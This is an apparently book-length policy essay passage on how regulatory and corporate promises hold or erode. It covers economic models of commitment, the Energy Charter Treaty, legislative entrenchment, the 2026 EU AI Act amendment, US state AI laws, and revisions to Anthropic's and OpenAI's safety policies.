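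The second theorem deals with time inconsistency. Among the policies that share this guarantee, only the speed limit gives the regulator no reason to change it later, at least when the technology has a finite number of possible levels. Suppose a different policy pays the firm more as it gets closer to the cap. The regulator would later do better to cancel the payments so that the firm was free to stop early if it saw trouble, and the firm can foresee this.

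A regulator that promises to hold a cap on training computation fixed for ten years will want to raise it if three years of testing turn up no danger. A promise to follow a rule, raising the cap after good results and holding it after bad ones, is easier to keep, because the regulator will want to do what it promised when the results arrive. Koh and Sanguanmoo think that, in hindsight, the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments looks premature, since further scaling taught people a great deal without causing significant harm.

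The result is limited in scope. It treats a rule as time-consistent if no alternative does at least as well against every possible kind of firm and better against some, so a regulator that felt sure which kind it was facing might still want to change course. The regulator in the model also cares only about society's welfare, which leaves out elections, lobbying and the threat of being overtaken by a rival state. Finally, the firm in the model doesn't have to sink any money before it starts. A company deciding whether to build a data centre would still have to guess where the cap will be in five years, which even an honest regulator could not tell it.

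### When firms want a rule to bind them

Regulation can solve a hold-up problem between companies. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that makes a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it for some use, such as medical screening. The maker invests in safety first, the specialist adds to it, and they share the revenue.

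In their simplest case, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Suppose they split the revenue equally. Three possible rules then give these results:

| Minimum safety the rule requires | Safety the maker adds | Final safety | Maker's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 from the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
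| 0.50 from the maker, 1.00 from the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The weak rule in the second row lowers safety. It requires slightly less safety than the two firms would have reached without it, but the maker adds nothing because it knows the specialist must meet the standard alone if necessary. Laufer and colleagues prove that in this simple version, some weak rule aimed only at specialists will lower safety whenever both firms receive a share of the revenue. A rule that erodes until it requires slightly less than firms ordinarily do could therefore be worse than no rule.

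Under the rule that covers both firms, safety doubles and each firm earns a third more. The firms could not have reached this result by promising each other to invest more. If the maker added 0.50 first, the specialist would do best to add only 0.25, which would raise its own profit to about 0.313 and leave the maker with 0.125. The maker expects this, so it invests less. The rule works as a commitment device because it stops the specialist from adding less than it promised, which may help explain why some AI companies ask for regulation.

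Laufer and colleagues assume that the rule stays in force. If it might lapse after the maker has invested, the maker gains from the rule only if it is at least 50 percent likely to survive until the specialist's turn. The specialist gains from the rule at the start, but once the maker has invested, it would gain even more from repeal. A company's support for a safety law before it passes is therefore a poor guide to what its lobbyists will want two years later. The model doesn't include competing developers, so it can't be used to determine whether such a rule would slow a race.

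### The Energy Charter Treaty

In the Energy Charter Treaty, governments made investors a very strong promise, backed by compensation, outside judges and a long delay before any government could escape its obligations. Morgandi and Bartels (2023), in *Exiting the Energy Charter Treaty under the law of treaties*, trace the treaty to the collapse of the Soviet Union. Western European states wanted secure oil and gas from the former Soviet bloc, and countries in the bloc wanted foreign money. But a Western company that built a pipeline in Kazakhstan, for example, would depend on how the country's next government chose to treat it.

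The Energy Charter Treaty, which took effect in 1998, obliges governments to treat foreign energy investors fairly and to compensate them for expropriation. An investor with a complaint can take the government to international arbitration instead of relying on its courts. A state must wait five years after joining before it can give notice of withdrawal, which takes effect a year later. A survival clause then protects existing investments for another twenty years, so a state that joins has some obligations for at least 26 years.

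The largest group of claims came from solar and wind investors in Spain, which had attracted them with *feed-in tariffs*, or guaranteed prices for renewable power. Between 2010 and 2014 Spain withdrew the tariffs and added new levies, and investors responded with more than 50 arbitration cases, according to Chambers' *Investor-State Arbitration 2025* (2025). This was close to a textbook hold-up, because an investor cannot move a solar farm to another country, and the farm costs so little to run that its owner will keep selling power even at a much lower price.

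The investors argued that Spain had changed the terms retroactively, after they had relied on its promises. Spain answered that it could no longer afford the subsidies after the financial crisis, and that investors could expect a reasonable return but not the same tariff for decades. Both arguments have some force. A government that can't adjust a subsidy in a deep recession has promised too much, but the investors had built the plants because of Spain's promise.

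Defenders of the treaty say that such cases show its value for clean energy. Researchers at the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) looked at 133 cases begun before August 2020 and found that 76 concerned renewables, but 46 of those were against Spain. Investors had won twelve of the decided cases against Spain and only two of eleven against other countries. The researchers also note that about three quarters of the world's renewable investment between 2013 and 2018 was domestic, which the treaty doesn't protect, and that no clear evidence shows the treaty increased investment. IISD, which wants states to leave the treaty, treats the lack of renewable claims against 46 members as a sign that the treaty gives little protection there. That inference seems too quick, because some of those governments may have kept their promises for fear of a claim.

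The treaty did not stop Spain from cutting the tariffs, and investors who won cases have usually not been paid. Economía Digital's *España pierde en Singapur la batalla por los 291 millones* (2026) reports that, by the companies' count, Spain had 27 unpaid awards in October 2026, worth about €1.75 billion, plus over €595 million in financial and legal costs. Investors have pursued the money in other countries. El Español's *La Justicia de Estados Unidos suma cuatro nuevas condenas contra España* (2026) reports 13 judgments against Spain in the United States alone. But a Belgian court sided with Spain later in October 2026 in a case worth €75.7 million, according to Economía Digital's *España logra una victoria judicial en Bélgica por los laudos renovables* (2026).

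Spain also has the European Commission's support. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that the treaty's arbitration clause does not apply between an investor from one member state and the government of another. The Commission treats payment of the awards as state aid, which EU law restricts. In June 2026 it argued in an American case that Spain could not legally pay (Euronews, *EU Commission to defend Spain in €106m US energy lawsuit*, 2026). Sánchez de la Cruz reports that the Commission is even investigating the one payment Spain has made (*Bruselas investiga el único pago que ha hecho España por los laudos*, 2026).

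European governments finally left over a different complaint, that the treaty protects coal plants and oil fields as well as wind farms. In 2021 the energy companies RWE and Uniper brought claims over the Dutch decision to phase out coal power by 2030. Critics argued that the prospect of such claims made climate policy more expensive and discouraged governments from attempting it. This *regulatory chill* is hard to measure, because it consists of laws that governments never passed. Morgandi and Bartels cite one estimate of the legal exposure, that the United Kingdom could avoid liability for oil and gas projects worth $5.3 billion on average by leaving the treaty.

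Members of the Energy Charter Treaty first tried to amend it, in talks that began in 2017. The EU proposed ending protection for new fossil fuel investments from August 2023 and for existing ones by 2040. Other parties objected, including Japan, which saw no need for any change, and the resulting text of June 2022 let each state decide whether to remove the protection. Between August and November that year, Poland, Spain, the Netherlands, France, Slovenia, Germany and Luxembourg moved towards leaving. EU governments approved the EU's own exit in 2024, saying the treaty no longer fitted the Paris Agreement on climate change (Xinhua, *EU, Euratom to withdraw from Energy Charter Treaty*, 2024).

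The EU left the Energy Charter Treaty on 28 June 2025. The remaining members had finished the amended text in December 2024, but IISD's *Why Coordinated Withdrawal From the Energy Charter Treaty Remains Essential* reports that no state appeared to have ratified it by the time the EU left. The amendment procedure was meant to keep the treaty's promise stable, but it made leaving the easier way to change that promise. Members who wanted a correction had spent more than seven years on an amendment, while leaving required only one year's notice.

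Leaving the treaty did not end the obligations, because the survival clause protects existing investments in the EU until June 2045, as the law firm Cuatrecasas noted in *The EU and Euratom withdraw from the Energy Charter Treaty* (2024). EU governments have tried to stop the clause from applying between member states. In the *Agreement on the interpretation and application of the Energy Charter Treaty* (2026), they declare that the arbitration clause "cannot and never could" support a claim by an investor from one member state against another, and that the survival clause therefore has no effect on such claims. They base this on the Court of Justice's ruling and the primacy of EU law among members. A German fund that bought a Spanish solar farm in 2008 would probably see the agreement as governments denying a promise they had made.

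An investor from Japan or Switzerland can still rely on the clause. Schaugg and Nikièma (2024), in *Model Inter Se Agreement to Neutralize the Survival Clause*, propose that the EU and willing non-EU parties cancel it between themselves too. General treaty law lets some parties modify a treaty among themselves if the treaty doesn't prohibit this, other parties keep their rights, and the change is compatible with the treaty's purpose. Schaugg and Nikièma think their proposal meets these conditions because the treaty is a set of two-way bargains. They acknowledge that several scholars, including Morgandi and Bartels, disagree.

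The treaty's drafters used the same general language to protect a promised tariff and a coal plant that later governments would want to close. If states offered data-centre investors similar protection, those investors could bring the same kind of claim over a later agreement to cap training, even if every government had good safety reasons for the cap. A narrower promise might entitle investors to compensation when a government goes back on a price or a licence term, but not when it tightens a safety limit in response to new evidence. Lawyers would dispute which of the two had happened, and a twenty-year survival clause would let those disputes continue long after the original chips had been scrapped.

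## How statutes resist change, and how AI statutes have changed

A government that joined the Energy Charter Treaty took on some obligations for at least 26 years. An ordinary statute offers no comparable commitment, because the legislature that passes it usually can't stop a later one from repealing it. Many statutes last for decades anyway, mostly for political and procedural reasons. But the first amendment to the EU's AI Act took effect within two years of the Act itself.

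### Why a legislature can't bind its successors

When two statutes conflict, American and British courts generally apply the later one, even if the earlier one declares itself permanent. Britain's Parliament tried to avoid this in 2011 with a law that allowed an early election only after a vote of no confidence or if two thirds of all MPs voted for one. In 2019 the government tried three times to get the 434 votes it needed and failed. It then introduced a short bill to hold an election despite the 2011 law. That bill needed only a simple majority, and it passed the House of Commons in a day.

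The US Supreme Court took a similar view in 1879. An Ohio statute had "permanently established" a county seat in the town of Canfield, and the Court held that a later legislature could move it.

Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part II)* (2013) quotes an argument by the legal scholars John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport against letting a legislature bind its successors. If the Senate could pass a rule that stopped all future tax increases, the rule would work like a constitutional ban on them. A legislature with that power could bypass the American constitution's own, much harder amendment procedure. Others object on the democratic ground that today's voters should be able to govern themselves.

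Posner and Vermeule (2002), in *Legislative Entrenchment*, reject these arguments and would let legislatures bind their successors, within other constitutional limits. They imagine a law that bans bicycles from a park and adds that only a two-thirds majority can lift the ban. A later majority might repeal the two-thirds clause and then the ban, so the clause must also require two-thirds for its own repeal. One of their reasons for allowing entrenchment is time inconsistency. Lenders might charge a government less interest if a future government needed a supermajority to repudiate the debt. They also point out that legislatures already shorten the life of some laws with expiry dates, and they see entrenchment as the same kind of adjustment in the other direction.

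The comparison between entrenchment and expiry dates is weaker than it looks, because an expiry date leaves the next legislature freer, while entrenchment restricts it. A narrow majority could also entrench a law that never had broad support. In a chamber of 100 members, 51 could ban large training runs and require 67 votes to lift the ban. If 66 members wanted to lift it after an election, they could not. Requiring 67 votes to entrench the ban would answer this objection, but few AI laws would then qualify.

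Evasion is a more practical difficulty. Posner and Vermeule list ways to undo the bicycle ban without repealing it, such as ordering the park police to concentrate on litter, or closing the park and reopening it as a "recreational area". They reply that courts and legislatures already have to recognise disguised conflicts between laws. But they take no position on whether courts should enforce an entrenched statute against a later legislature. A government could escape an entrenched cap on training by no longer paying the inspectors, and it is hard to see what a court would do about that.

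American law allows one partial way around the problem. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court restated the principle that one legislature can't bind another, but held that the government had broken its contracts with several financial institutions when Congress changed the banking rules. Congress could change the rules, but the government was liable for damages.

### What keeps statutes in place

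Writing a rule into a constitution gives it the strongest legal protection, and California's ballot measures offer a level between that and an ordinary statute. The state's legislature can't amend a law that voters passed by ballot unless the voters approve the change or the law itself permits it. California's 2020 privacy law, which also led to rules on automated decisions, permits amendments by simple majority, but only if they further its purposes. Legislators can therefore strengthen privacy easily but need voters' approval to weaken it. An AI safety law could copy this, though it would be slow to correct if it proved too strict, and courts would have to decide which amendments made people safer.

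Legislatures can also make repeal slow without forbidding it. Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part I)* (2013) considers a law that fixes the location of the capital. The two houses could limit when anyone may introduce a bill to move the capital, require hearings first, or demand supermajorities at some stages. Opponents of entrenchment would accept at least some of these rules. The US Senate's 60-vote requirement for ending debate similarly protects most federal statutes, but it also makes them hard to pass.

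Politics can protect a law better than formal legal rules can. A public pension, for example, is hard to abolish once millions of people receive it. Levinson and Sachs (2015) distinguish *formal* entrenchment, which relies on legal rules, from *functional* entrenchment, in which a majority changes the conditions for later decisions, such as by redrawing electoral districts, admitting a new state, or moving a decision to an agency or an international body. *Superstatutory Entrenchment* (2011) discusses a book by William Eskridge and John Ferejohn, who emphasize the social movements that win major statutes and the agencies that put them into practice.

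Testing laboratories, auditors and compliance staff whose income depends on AI laws could protect them in this way, as could people who have used the laws to challenge a decision. But most of these groups appear only after a law starts to apply. Before then, companies can already see what it will cost them, while hardly anyone has benefited from it. An AI law is therefore particularly easy to weaken between its passage and its application, and delaying its application prolongs that period.

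### How long constitutions survive

Constitutions provide the best data on whether a text lasts longer when it is hard to amend. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, traced the constitutional history of every independent state from 1789 to 2006. They counted 792 constitutions, of which 192 were still in force. The average lifespan was 17 years, and they estimated that 19 percent would last to age 50.

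They used an *event-history model*, which estimates the risk that something will end in a given year and can include cases that haven't ended yet. The model accounted for wars, coups, ethnic divisions, economic development and several other influences. To measure ease of amendment, they estimated how often a country with a given amendment procedure would use it if the country were average in every other way. They couldn't just count amendments, because the turmoil that leads a country to amend its constitution may also lead the country to replace it.

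By that measure, a constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70 percent chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13 percent for one that was a standard deviation harder to amend. Constitutions also lasted longer if a court could reinterpret them.

Elkins and colleagues explain this by what leaders do when a constitution restricts them. In 1937 Getúlio Vargas, whom Brazil's constitution barred from re-election, declared the three-year-old document void and replaced it. In the 1990s presidents in Brazil and Argentina faced similar limits but could change them by amendment, and both constitutions survived.

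These examples are a problem for anyone who wants a credible promise. Brazil's later constitution lasted, but its ban on re-election did not, and the study counts only the survival of the document. If an AI treaty's cap were removed, a rival state that had relied on it would not be reassured that the rest of the text survived. The finding is a reason to make the framework of an AI law amendable, but weak evidence about how to protect a particular prohibition. According to Friedman (2014), in *The Endurance of State Constitutions*, the same three scholars also warn in their later book against making amendment too easy, because a constitution that anybody can change at will no longer sets stable limits on ordinary politics.

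Two of the three, Ginsburg and Melton, have since questioned how much amendment procedures matter. In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All* (2014), they argue that a country's *amendment culture*, meaning its habits and attitudes about changing its constitution, predicts amendments better than the formal rule does. They measured amendment culture by how often the country had amended its previous constitution, and found no statistically significant effect from the formal procedures. This result is about how often constitutions change, not how long they last, but it still weakens the 2007 estimate, which relied on procedures to predict how often a country would amend its constitution.

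*The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability* (2016) notes that other scholars had severely criticised the earlier methods, and gives Greece as a good example of why procedures can mislead. Greece requires a general election between two parliamentary stages of an amendment so that the people have a say, but in practice voters choose a party for other reasons and the election mainly adds delay. In *Norway's Enduring Constitution*, Ginsburg and Melton still credit flexibility for the long life of Norway's 1814 constitution. They may well be right about Norway, but the gap between 70 and 13 percent is probably too large to take at face value.

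### Which parts of the EU's AI Act are hard to change

The AI Act combines several levels of revisability in one law.

| Part of the Act | Main articles | How it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices, main duties, start dates | 5, 8–15, 113 | New legislation |
| List of high-risk uses, computing threshold, technical documentation | 7, 51(3), 11(3), 53(5)–(6) | Delegated act |
| Explanations of how to apply the rules | 96 | New guidelines |
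| Scheduled reviews | 112 | No direct change, but the Commission may propose one |

Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits practices such as social scoring and collecting facial images indiscriminately from the internet. Changing these prohibitions takes ordinary legislation. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has to propose it, and both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, have to approve it. Changing them requires no special majority, so they are no more entrenched than the Act's rules on paperwork for small companies. But a new majority in the European Parliament can't repeal them by itself, as a majority in the British Parliament could repeal a statute, because it can't force the Commission to make a proposal.

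A *delegated act* is a measure by which the Commission changes non-essential parts of a law, using a power the legislators gave it. Under Article 97, a delegated act takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against objecting. Parliament or the Council can also withdraw the power at any time. The original powers run for five years from August 2024 and renew automatically unless either institution opposes renewal.

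Article 7 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission add high-risk uses to Annex III, which covers areas such as hiring, education and credit. An added use must fall within one of the listed areas and be at least as risky as the uses already there. The Commission can remove a use only if it no longer poses a significant risk and removing it would not lower the overall level of protection. So, at least on paper, it is easier to add uses to the list than to remove them.

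Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model, which can perform many different tasks, could pose *systemic risk* if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and places it under stricter duties. The Commission can raise or lower this threshold as methods and hardware improve. This makes the threshold much easier to update than the cap in the treaty by Scher and colleagues, where either of two rival states could block a lasting change. It also lets a company that wants a higher threshold concentrate its lobbying on one institution.

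Guidelines are even easier to change, because the Commission can rewrite them without a vote in Parliament. They don't bind the courts, but they cover the meaning of the Article 5 prohibitions as well as technical duties. New guidelines that read a prohibition more narrowly could therefore weaken it in practice before anyone proposed to amend it.

Article 112 requires the Commission to consider each year whether the prohibitions and the high-risk list need changing, and to evaluate the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that. None of these reviews automatically ends or changes a rule. The Act's first amendment came before the first full evaluation.

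### The 2026 amendment

The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, were due to start on 2 August 2026. They include risk management, technical documentation and human oversight. Companies expected to show compliance by following *harmonised standards*, but the European standards bodies that write these detailed technical specifications were running late.

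The European Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) on 19 November 2025. Negotiators agreed on a text on 7 May 2026, and the member states' representatives confirmed it on 13 May, according to the Council of the European Union's *Letter sent to the European Parliament* (2026). The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July, just over eight months after the proposal and six days before the old deadline.

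The amendment moved the start of the duties for stand-alone AI systems to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI built into products such as medical devices and toys moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Commission had wanted the duties to start a set time after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, with the new dates as the latest possible start. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. With fixed dates, companies know when the duties will start, but the dates don't adjust to the progress of the standards, so the same problem could recur if the standards are still missing in 2027.

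The same amendment, passed by the ordinary procedure, both postponed existing duties and added two prohibitions that apply from 2 December 2026. They cover AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks these rules by selling a system meant to produce such material, or one that can easily and repeatedly produce it and lacks reasonable safeguards.

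Several other changes loosened the Act. Article 4 had required companies to ensure sufficient AI literacy among their staff, and now requires only that they take measures to support it. Legislators narrowed the definition of a *safety component*, which helps determine whether AI inside a product counts as high-risk. They also exempted machinery from most of the Act, though the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the separate law on machinery by August 2028. Article 2(13) now lets the Commission limit some high-risk duties where other product laws already give equal protection.

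Much of the Act kept its timetable. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to treat the amendment as a general pause, because the rules on general-purpose models and most transparency duties were not delayed. According to the law firm Cooley, Parliament and the Council also rejected some Commission proposals to loosen the Act. One would have let companies skip registering a system in a high-risk area if they decided for themselves that it posed little risk. They still have to register these systems, though with less paperwork.

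### Correction or erosion

The European Union's official explanation is that the original date had become impractical. In the recitals, which state the reasons for the law, it cites late standards and guidance, and member states' delays in setting up authorities to enforce the duties. It also argues that starting on time would have raised costs more than was justified. The case for correcting the date is reasonable, because the duties remained in the Act and legislators were willing to add prohibitions in the same text.

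But companies could still have complied without the standards. Following a harmonised standard gives a company a legal presumption that it complies, and a company without one can still try to prove compliance directly. That would have been expensive and uncertain, especially for small companies, but the risks to job applicants and borrowers had not changed. Industry had also been pressing for delay. In July 2025 more than forty European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, publicly asked for a two-year pause. Late standards and industry pressure partly overlap as explanations, because company experts do much of the standards writing and have little reason to hurry if they expect a missed deadline to postpone the law.

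On balance, the delay looks more like correction than erosion. The other changes are harder to judge, because late standards don't explain the weaker literacy duty or the narrower definition of a safety component. Legislators said that the literacy duty had burdened small companies and that the old definition had been unclear. Both claims could be true, but legislators would also make them if they had given in to pressure.

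Writing the start dates into the Act itself may have made the other changes more likely. Because only new legislation could move the dates, a scheduling problem gave everyone with a complaint about the Act an opportunity to reopen it. If the Commission had been able to postpone a duty once, for a limited time and only because standards were missing, legislators could have dealt with the delay separately, and it would have been easier to tell which changes concerned the standards.

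A second postponement would be better evidence of erosion, particularly if the standards were ready by then. The recitals call for the Commission to have supporting measures in place in time to avoid further delays, so the same excuse would be hard to use again.

### What early preparation cost

Suppose a company spent 100 to have its hiring software ready by August 2026. If it could have earned 10 percent a year on that money elsewhere, spending it sixteen months too early cost about 13.5. If the final standards then require it to redo a fifth of the work, it loses another 20, for a total of about a third of the original investment. The amendment doesn't compensate the company for these losses, and a rival that had bet on a delay would have avoided both.

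The loss depends on how much of the work was useful anyway. Testing may have uncovered faults, and a bank or hospital might prefer a supplier that can document how its system works. A company that had only trained its staff and listed its AI systems probably lost very little, but one that had turned down customers or held back a product to meet the deadline could have lost far more than the cost of the tests.

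The delay will also have effects after December 2027. Under Article 111, the high-risk duties generally don't apply to systems already on the market when the duties start, unless their design changes significantly. If a company has lawfully sold a single unit of a model by then, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030. The delay therefore gave companies sixteen more months to bring products to market under this exemption. The exemption matters less for software that changes every few weeks, if regulators treat those changes as significant.

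Companies will also remember that waiting worked out better than preparing. Cooley advises its readers to keep preparing, which is sensible given the size of the possible fines. But a manager who prepared on time in 2026 will probably find it harder to get funding for compliance work in 2027.

### Colorado, California and the federal government

Colorado postponed its AI law before it took effect. The 2024 statute required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and urged legislators to improve it before its start date of 1 February 2026. They met in a special session in August 2025 but couldn't agree on a rewrite, so they moved the start to 30 June 2026. Legislators can agree to delay a law even when they disagree about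 what is wrong with it, so a delay doesn't reliably show that anyone has found a mistake.

California built a review into its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the largest of them must publish how they manage catastrophic risks. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of the models and developers covered. The legislature must pass a new statute to adopt the advice, whereas in the EU the Commission can change the comparable threshold itself. California's arrangement better protects the threshold from an official sympathetic to developers, but an outdated number could stay in force for years if legislators were busy or divided.

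State laws face a further risk of *pre-emption*, in which a valid federal law overrides them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the provision. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened some states' broadband funding, and called for a federal law to replace state rules that conflicted with his policy.

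Supporters of pre-emption argue that companies can't reasonably follow fifty different sets of rules. That is a fair concern about the states' laws as a group, but it doesn't show that any particular safety duty is mistaken, and the 2025 House provision would have suspended many state rules without setting a federal standard to replace them. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, but it can make companies less sure that the statute will last. A company that expects a court or Congress to remove a duty has much the same reason to put off complying as one that expects the state to postpone it.

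## Company policies and political accords that can be changed at will

Company safety policies and informal political accords are the easiest promises to revise. A company usually needs only its board's approval to rewrite its safety policy, and two presidents can drop a spoken agreement without telling anyone. By contrast, even delaying an AI statute takes a vote in a legislature.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

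Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy matched levels of AI capability to the safeguards each would need. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind. The 2024 version was more direct, committing the company "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

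The third version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped that commitment. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For AI that could dramatically speed up the work of a top research team, it recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that even users backed by powerful states couldn't do catastrophic harm with it. Anthropic's own plan for that level includes security research, detailed logs of its internal development and published risk reports, but it doesn't require the company to stop if it can't make the argument.

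Anthropic's reason is that risk depends on every developer. If a careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and a board member who preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". (Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens, and writers on commitment have used the image for decades.)

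In an appendix, Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations. If it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained or until it loses its lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk and it has not yet done the same. Neither commitment covers a close race against a careless rival, where the temptation to continue is strongest. Anthropic also decides for itself which situation it is in, and it admits that it will often lack the information to be sure.

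Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a filing of 10 November in which Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. The company based this on the models it expected to build, and had written a day earlier that its newest released model probably fell short. If the appendix still reads as it did in February, Anthropic may be obliged to delay, depending on how close it thinks its competitors are, a judgement outsiders can't check.

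### Was it erosion?

Anthropic cites competition, a pressure that can erode rules. But it also argues that pausing alone would not make the world safer, and if that is right, the reason for the promise no longer held. Whether it is right depends on whether a pause by one leading developer would slow the others or let them overtake it, and nobody has tried it.

The timing counts somewhat against Anthropic. It wrote in its policy that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for, so it gave up the promise before competition had made it unworkable. The old policy was also becoming more demanding when the company replaced it. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed one of its AI research thresholds. Crossing that threshold would have required a written case about the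 risks of misaligned models, which is much less demanding than a pause.

Some earlier revisions were similarly ambiguous. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. Its new policy extended the interval to six months because, the company said, rushing made the tests worse. In May 2025, about a week before releasing its first model under its next security standard, it stopped requiring that standard to protect against sophisticated insiders. The explanation for the longer interval is plausible, and the company called the security change minor, but both changes relaxed an obligation just as it had become inconvenient.

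Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. Anthropic did not formally break its commitments, because the policy always allowed the board to amend it. But some people had presumably relied on the promise to pause without thinking much about the amendment clause. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many recruits chose the company for one or another of its responsible practices. An engineer who turned down other offers because of the promise to pause is in a weaker version of the same position as the investor who built a solar farm in Spain.

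The criticism grew as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, announced *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The statement doesn't name the pledges. If it means the February change, "quietly" is unfair, since Anthropic published the new text and its reasons. A better complaint is that the company still benefits from a reputation the old promise helped build. The signatories include Nate Soares, who wants the race to superintelligence stopped, and Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of faster development, so they don't agree on what Anthropic should have promised.

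Anthropic's shares went on sale the next day. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the sale raised more than $81 billion, a record, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Dropping the pledge evidently didn't scare investors off, but they may have preferred a company with fewer reasons to stop. The sale is therefore poor evidence about whether regulators or rival developers now trust Anthropic less.

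We can't know whether Anthropic would have kept its old promise, because it never had to pause under it. On 30 November, nine months after dropping the pledge, it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could catch up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). A company can evidently hold back without having promised to. But this pause applies to release, and Amodei still calls pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic can also end the release pause whenever it likes, so a competitor deciding how fast to move has little reason to count on it.

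### Policies that loosen when a rival's do

Anthropic said in a footnote to its 2024 policy that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For the higher "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development. But in April 2025, OpenAI similarly announced in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than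 the other developer's.

OpenAI's policy keeps its safeguards in place until the company confirms that a rival has failed to maintain similar ones, while Anthropic's main promises to delay apply only once it has good evidence about its rivals. Companies usually know little about what their rivals are doing, so OpenAI's policy is usually the stricter one on this point.

OpenAI's safeguards could still weaken in steps. Suppose safeguards could be scored out of ten, with OpenAI at nine, and a competitor releases a dangerous model with safeguards at four. OpenAI could drop to five and still be more protective than the competitor. If another developer then released a similar model at two, OpenAI could drop to three. Each time, it could argue that a model with weaker safeguards was already available, so its own change added little risk. If other developers reasoned the same way, the least careful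 company would end up setting the standard for everyone. The requirement to announce each adjustment would at least let outsiders see this happening.

### The trust that elects Anthropic's board

A company can try to make its promises sturdier by giving power to people who don't profit from breaking them. Anthropic created a Long-Term Benefit Trust for this purpose, with trustees who have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before the share sale, sets out who controls what:

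| Who holds the votes | What they control |
|---|---|
| The trust | Electing and removing a majority of the board |
| A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of the vote on general matters, including the other directors |
| Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| Public shareholders | One vote per share on general matters, where the founders can outvote them |

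This gives Anthropic some protection from investors who might want to replace the board with a less cautious one. But it only determines who chooses the directors, who remain free to decide almost anything. Under the February policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes to it, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the trust. The trust has no veto, though it could later replace directors whose decision it disliked. A revision in April 2026 let the trust request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. Because those powers come from the policy, the board could remove them by amending it.

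The trust can also be changed. Anthropic said in 2023 that most changes would need the trustees' agreement, but that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, writes that the trust's power has no end date but can be amended. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

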